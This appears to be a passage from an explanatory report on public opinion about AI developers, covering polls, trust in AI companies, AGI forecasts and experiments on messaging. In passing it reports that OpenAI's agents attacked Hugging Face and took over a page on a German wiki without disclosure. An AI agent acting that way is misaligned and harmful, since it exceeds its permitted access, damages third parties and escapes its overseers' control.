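
- a senior national security official said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
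- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Afterwards the participants said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

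Most of the articles had little effect on people's answers. People weakly agreed with both statements whichever article they read, and their answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other. The official's call to stay ahead of China didn't noticeably raise support for military investment. The exception was the article quoting Musk, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

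The result is evidence against advertising the race, but weaker evidence than it appears. Every participant, including those who read no article, had already read that an arms race was under way, so Zhang and Dafoe measured only what the official's call added to the race claim, not the effect of the claim itself. With about 500 people in each group, they could also have missed a shift of a few percentage points, which would be enough to swing a close election. And one short article is much less exposure than voters get from a campaign that repeats the same message for months.

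The Musk result needs some caution too. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if no article had any effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of significance by luck. Oddly, Hawking's article gave much the same warning about war but had no effect. Perhaps his appeal to common humanity weakened the warning, or perhaps people listened to Musk because of who he was. Musk now owns an AI developer and spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, so the same words from him might not have the same effect today.

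## Public trust in AI developers

Some critics argue that years of talk about imminent AGI and a race with China have reduced public trust in AI developers. No single critic makes the whole argument, which is roughly as follows.

People notice that AI developers push back their predicted dates for AGI, and those who remember the earlier dates have less reason to believe new ones. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI timelines shift with funding cycles, and Altman has admitted that he and others in the industry were too ambitious about them.

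People notice who gains from AI developers' claims. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* compares AI with vaccines, which 64% of Americans considered extremely important in 2001 and only 40% in 2024. The article attributes this decline less to new evidence about vaccines than to a belief that drug companies put profit before safety and had captured their regulators. According to the article, people are starting to suspect AI companies of similar behavior.

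Developers give different messages to different audiences. Altman talked about China to national security officials and about the dangers of AGI to people worried about safety. The political consultancy Veleonis argues in *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) that the industry made its case to investors and policymakers but never convinced voters. The Blaze Media opinion column *AI’s PR is in the toilet — for good reason* points to executives who speculate openly about catastrophe and then ask the public to trust them. Its examples include Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

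Officials who repeat the claims can lose credibility along with the developers. The scientists who asked von der Leyen to retract her forecast said such remarks damaged Europe's reputation as a source of reliable knowledge.

Polling fits the explanation that people distrust AI developers because they see them as self-interested. In a Quinnipiac University poll, only 5% of Americans said the organisations leading AI development represent their interests, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The poll fits badly with the explanation that developers lost trust by breaking promises, because 51% said AI was advancing faster than they had expected. People can also distrust a company that keeps its promises if they dislike what it promised.

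### What people distrust

Headlines about "trust in AI" mix up trust in the technology, in the companies that make it, and in the government that is supposed to regulate it. The Pew figures below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| What Americans told the pollster | Earlier | Latest |
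|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in 2026 |
| Trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac) | About the same in April 2025 | 21% in 2026 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | 59% in August 2024 | 59% in February 2026 |
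| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 62% in August 2024 | 67% in February 2026 |

Pew found no change in public distrust of AI companies over 18 months. During that time, Masayoshi Son said at the White House that AGI was coming very, very soon, OpenAI told the government that China was determined to overtake the United States, and the American Edge Project publicized the race with China on television. If those claims were eroding trust in developers, distrust should have risen at least slightly.

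Trust may have fallen earlier. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that Americans' feelings towards technology companies had worsened sharply since 2015, before most people had heard of AGI. Trust might also have risen if developers had not made the claims, though the evidence for this is weak. The share of adults who use chatbots grew from about a third to about half between the two Pew surveys, and heavy users of AI trust its makers more than other people do, but people who already trusted the companies were probably more likely to become heavy users.

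Trust in AI companies is low. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The result is unflattering to Anthropic, though it also supports the company's proposal for mandatory independent testing. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. That is higher than Pew's 59%, but CNN's figure includes people with a little trust.

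In the Veleonis poll of 1,566 registered voters, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had net positive ratings, averaging 20 points, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI had net negative ones, ranging from 20 to 42 points. These reputations seem to depend a good deal on products and old scandals. Google is a frontier developer, and one of its best-known researchers says AGI has already arrived, but its rating may be positive because people have used its search engine for decades. Meta was unpopular over its handling of personal data long before it had an AI strategy. The poll's sample was also unusually wary of AI, with 68% more concerned than excited, compared with Pew's 52%.

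### When opinion changed

Concern about AI rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every Pew survey since. The December survey took place two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, and developers issued some of their starkest warnings. In May 2023, Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chatbots, the warnings, or the news coverage of both could have caused the rise.

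The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI grew from 33% in the summer of 2023 to 48% in early 2026, and AI developers' claims became bolder, but public concern about AI stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that people trust AI less the more they hear such claims, though perhaps everyone whom the claims could worry was already worried.

The average stayed steady because changes in different age groups cancelled out. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. Both groups could hear the same developers, so something else must explain the difference, and jobs are the obvious candidate. Over the same period, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% among young adults, but only from 69% to 72% among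 people aged 50 to 64. Companies have given them reason to expect this. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs between them on a single day in April 2026, and that both cited their investment in AI.

Fear for jobs isn't a completely separate explanation, though. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so a forecast that AGI is near is also a forecast about employment. A student's worry about finding a first job may come from a developer's claims, a layoff or a friend who couldn't find work.

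Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart. In 2024 they had about the same confidence in AI companies, but by February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in them. Confidence in the government to regulate AI changed much more. The share with little or none rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Trump replaced Biden between the two surveys, so these shifts are what one would expect if people judge AI policy partly by who is in charge. They make it unlikely that officials lost credibility by repeating developers' claims. The claims may still have contributed indirectly to the shifts, since Altman appeared beside Trump at the White House because of the race with China.

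Other fears are about things AI does already. In the Anthropic survey, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation, including deepfakes. Respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, gave the podcaster Robert Wiblin a somewhat different account, saying that people fear losing basic human abilities but also fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Both developers and decades of films have encouraged the fear of losing control.

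Accidents explain little of the trend so far, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after Pew's latest survey. The surveys were also too early to measure any effect of Altman's promise of AGI by the end of the year, the launch of GPT-6 Astra or the calls for a slowdown.

### Other countries

If American developers' claims cause distrust, the people who hear them most should be the most worried. Consistent with this, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. The gap with China is especially large. In a survey by the communications firm Edelman, 54% of people in China said they embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States (Semafor, *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’*, 2025).

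China is a poor comparison, however. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, so Chinese people have heard about it too, although their government has put much more emphasis on everyday uses. The government also controls what the press can report about companies. Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, makes this point about Edelman's next survey, in which China was one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose.

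That survey also found that trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide, as trust fell in nearly every kind of institution, including health care, education and banks. Hospitals and schools had made no promises about AGI, so a general loss of faith in institutions would explain at least part of any fall in trust in AI developers.

Europeans hear less from AI developers than Americans do but have many of the same worries. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI and automation, but that pessimism about their effect on jobs was widespread. People who know little about AI probably don't follow AI executives' forecasts closely. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling companies (YouGov's *How do attitudes towards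 AI companies compare to other industries?*).

### What experiments have found

In March 2024, political scientists Baobao Zhang, who had helped run the 2018 experiment on race messages, and Anil Menon ran a similar experiment on claims that AGI is imminent. They divided 2,440 American adults into groups and told them that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income. ScienceBlog says instead that the 2060 forecast caused more worry, perhaps because the nearer dates were harder to believe. The effects were small in both accounts, and the experiment measured worry about jobs, not trust in AI developers.

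Marketing researchers have tested exaggeration more directly, though only about products. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) studied what they call AI-washing, in which a company lies about how much AI it uses. Each of their 401 participants read about a company that either used AI or didn't, and that either claimed to use it or denied it. Companies that falsely claimed to use AI suffered no penalty. But participants felt betrayed by companies that used AI and denied it, and judged them morally worse than companies that truthfully denied using it.

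The study's failure to find a penalty for boasting is weaker evidence than the penalty it found for denial. With about 100 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations, typically about half a point on a seven-point scale. A study led by Hector Gonzalez Jimenez of ESCP Business School did find a penalty for boasting, according to CMOtech. He and his colleagues analysed more than 8,600 social media posts from Amazon, Google and Apple and ran three experiments with 700 consumers. When companies promoted AI more than human expertise, people thought they were exaggerating and were less inclined to use the service. The two results are compatible, because people may dislike AI promotion whether or not the company is lying.

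*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about AI causing human extinction raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms, at least for individual opinion.

None of these experiments measured whether hearing a claim changed people's trust in the developer. Someone frightened by Amodei's warning might trust him more for giving it, or less for continuing to build what he warned about. A direct test would show one group a developer's AGI forecast, a second group the same forecast along with the developer's earlier missed dates, and a third group neither, then ask everyone how much they trust the company. If 15% of people trust AI companies initially, reliably detecting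 a fall to 12% would take about 2,000 people in each group, or 6,000 in all. Anthropic commissioned a larger survey than that in August 2026. This test would measure only the immediate effect of one message, while the argument is about the effect of hearing such messages for years.

### Whether developers say too little

The opposite argument is that developers damage trust by playing down what they expect. Jacob Coxon said that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI expressed more fear in private than to the press, and OpenAI failed to disclose that its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. If people are more offended by a company's silence or denial than by its boasting, as Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla found, then playing down fears or not disclosing incidents could do more harm than an optimistic forecast.

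Anthropic published evidence of the gap between insiders and the public in October 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, while Anthropic put similar questions to its own staff, 1,334 of whom answered. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the same study, give most of these figures:

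| Expectation for 2030 | Anthropic staff | US public or workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% | 39% of adults |
| Share of their own work AI could do | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| AI could do at least 80% of their work | More than half agree | 5% of workers agree |
| Unemployment | Most expect over 12% | Most workers expect about 8% or less |
| Economic growth that year (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% (adults) |

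US unemployment was 4.2%, and the economy grew by 2.2% last year. An economy growing at that rate takes more than thirty years to double, while one growing at 17.1% a year takes about four and a half.

Anthropic's staff and the public mostly agree about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group think it can design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. They disagree about how fast it will improve. Nine in ten staff think AI will be able to do such a study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. If staff were relying mainly on secret models, one would expect them to rate present AI higher too.

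Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said the company published the results because it is about a year and a half ahead of the rest of the economy in using AI, so its experience may show what is coming. TecnoAndroid points out a conflict of interest, since the value of AI companies depends largely on what people expect future AI to do. The study came out a month before Anthropic sold shares. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to choose to work at Anthropic. But company leaders' forecasts have recently been more accurate than the public's.

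It is unclear whether hearing how fast Anthropic's staff expect AI to improve would make anyone trust the company more. In a 2024 Pew survey, 56% of AI experts thought AI would be good for the country over the next 20 years, but only 17% of the public did. The public expects less progress as well as less benefit. In the Anthropic study, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this was as true of the staff as of other workers. If Americans came to share the staff's view of how fast AI will improve, many would probably like AI even less, and they might also notice that 95% of staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year.

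Public expectations of AI can change quickly. Of the 7,613 adults Morning Consult surveyed in September, 44% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. A change that size is very unlikely to be chance in samples this large. Between the surveys, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that the AGI era had begun, and its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The rise could be a response to what developers said, what their models did, or both.

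### What low trust has cost the industry

Low trust hasn't kept people from using AI. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who use it for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, though their trust in its answers didn't change. Investors in the Anthropic share sale were counting on revenue that comes mostly from businesses, which can measure whether a tool is worth its price without trusting Anthropic's forecasts.

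The industry has met more resistance over data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, including 31% of Americans who strongly oppose them, while 21% are in favour. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures on them in November 2026.

Much of this opposition would exist even if everyone trusted the developers. In the Veleonis poll, half of voters named electricity, water or other environmental concerns, and 33% would oppose any nearby project. When asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to run data centres responsibly, 75% chose none or weren't sure, even though four of the eight were well liked. Trust matters more when a developer makes a promise that residents can't easily check, such as to pay for its own power lines.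 The claim that the United States is in a race with China doesn't seem to help in these disputes. Only 5% of the people Annenberg surveyed expected AI to have a good effect on US-China relations, so the claim may just bring to mind something else they don't like about AI.

Support for regulation is also high. In the Annenberg survey, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of hypothetical AI policies. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety ahead of innovation. The preference was strong in the United States and weaker in China, where the result could have been due to chance.

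Findings differ on whether distrust of AI companies leads people to support regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that Americans surveyed in 2023 who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation in general. The difference may come from the questions, since someone who trusts a company can still want some rules but will probably object to a ban. Both results are correlations, so they can't show how a fall in trust would affect support for regulation.

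Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trust the government are more likely to support regulation, which suggests that the loss of confidence in government could make new rules for developers less likely. But 77% of Democrats, who have lost the most confidence, want more regulation. Some of them may have said that the government can't regulate AI effectively because they think it isn't trying.

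Distrust may matter most after an accident. IPS Journal gives the example of Germany, where public opposition led the government to close its nuclear power plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Its other example, genetically modified food, is more encouraging for the AI industry. By 2020 only 27% of Americans thought such food was safe, though 88% of scientists in one survey did. American farmers still plant modified seed on more than 90% of their maize and soya fields, because it suits them and the government allows it.
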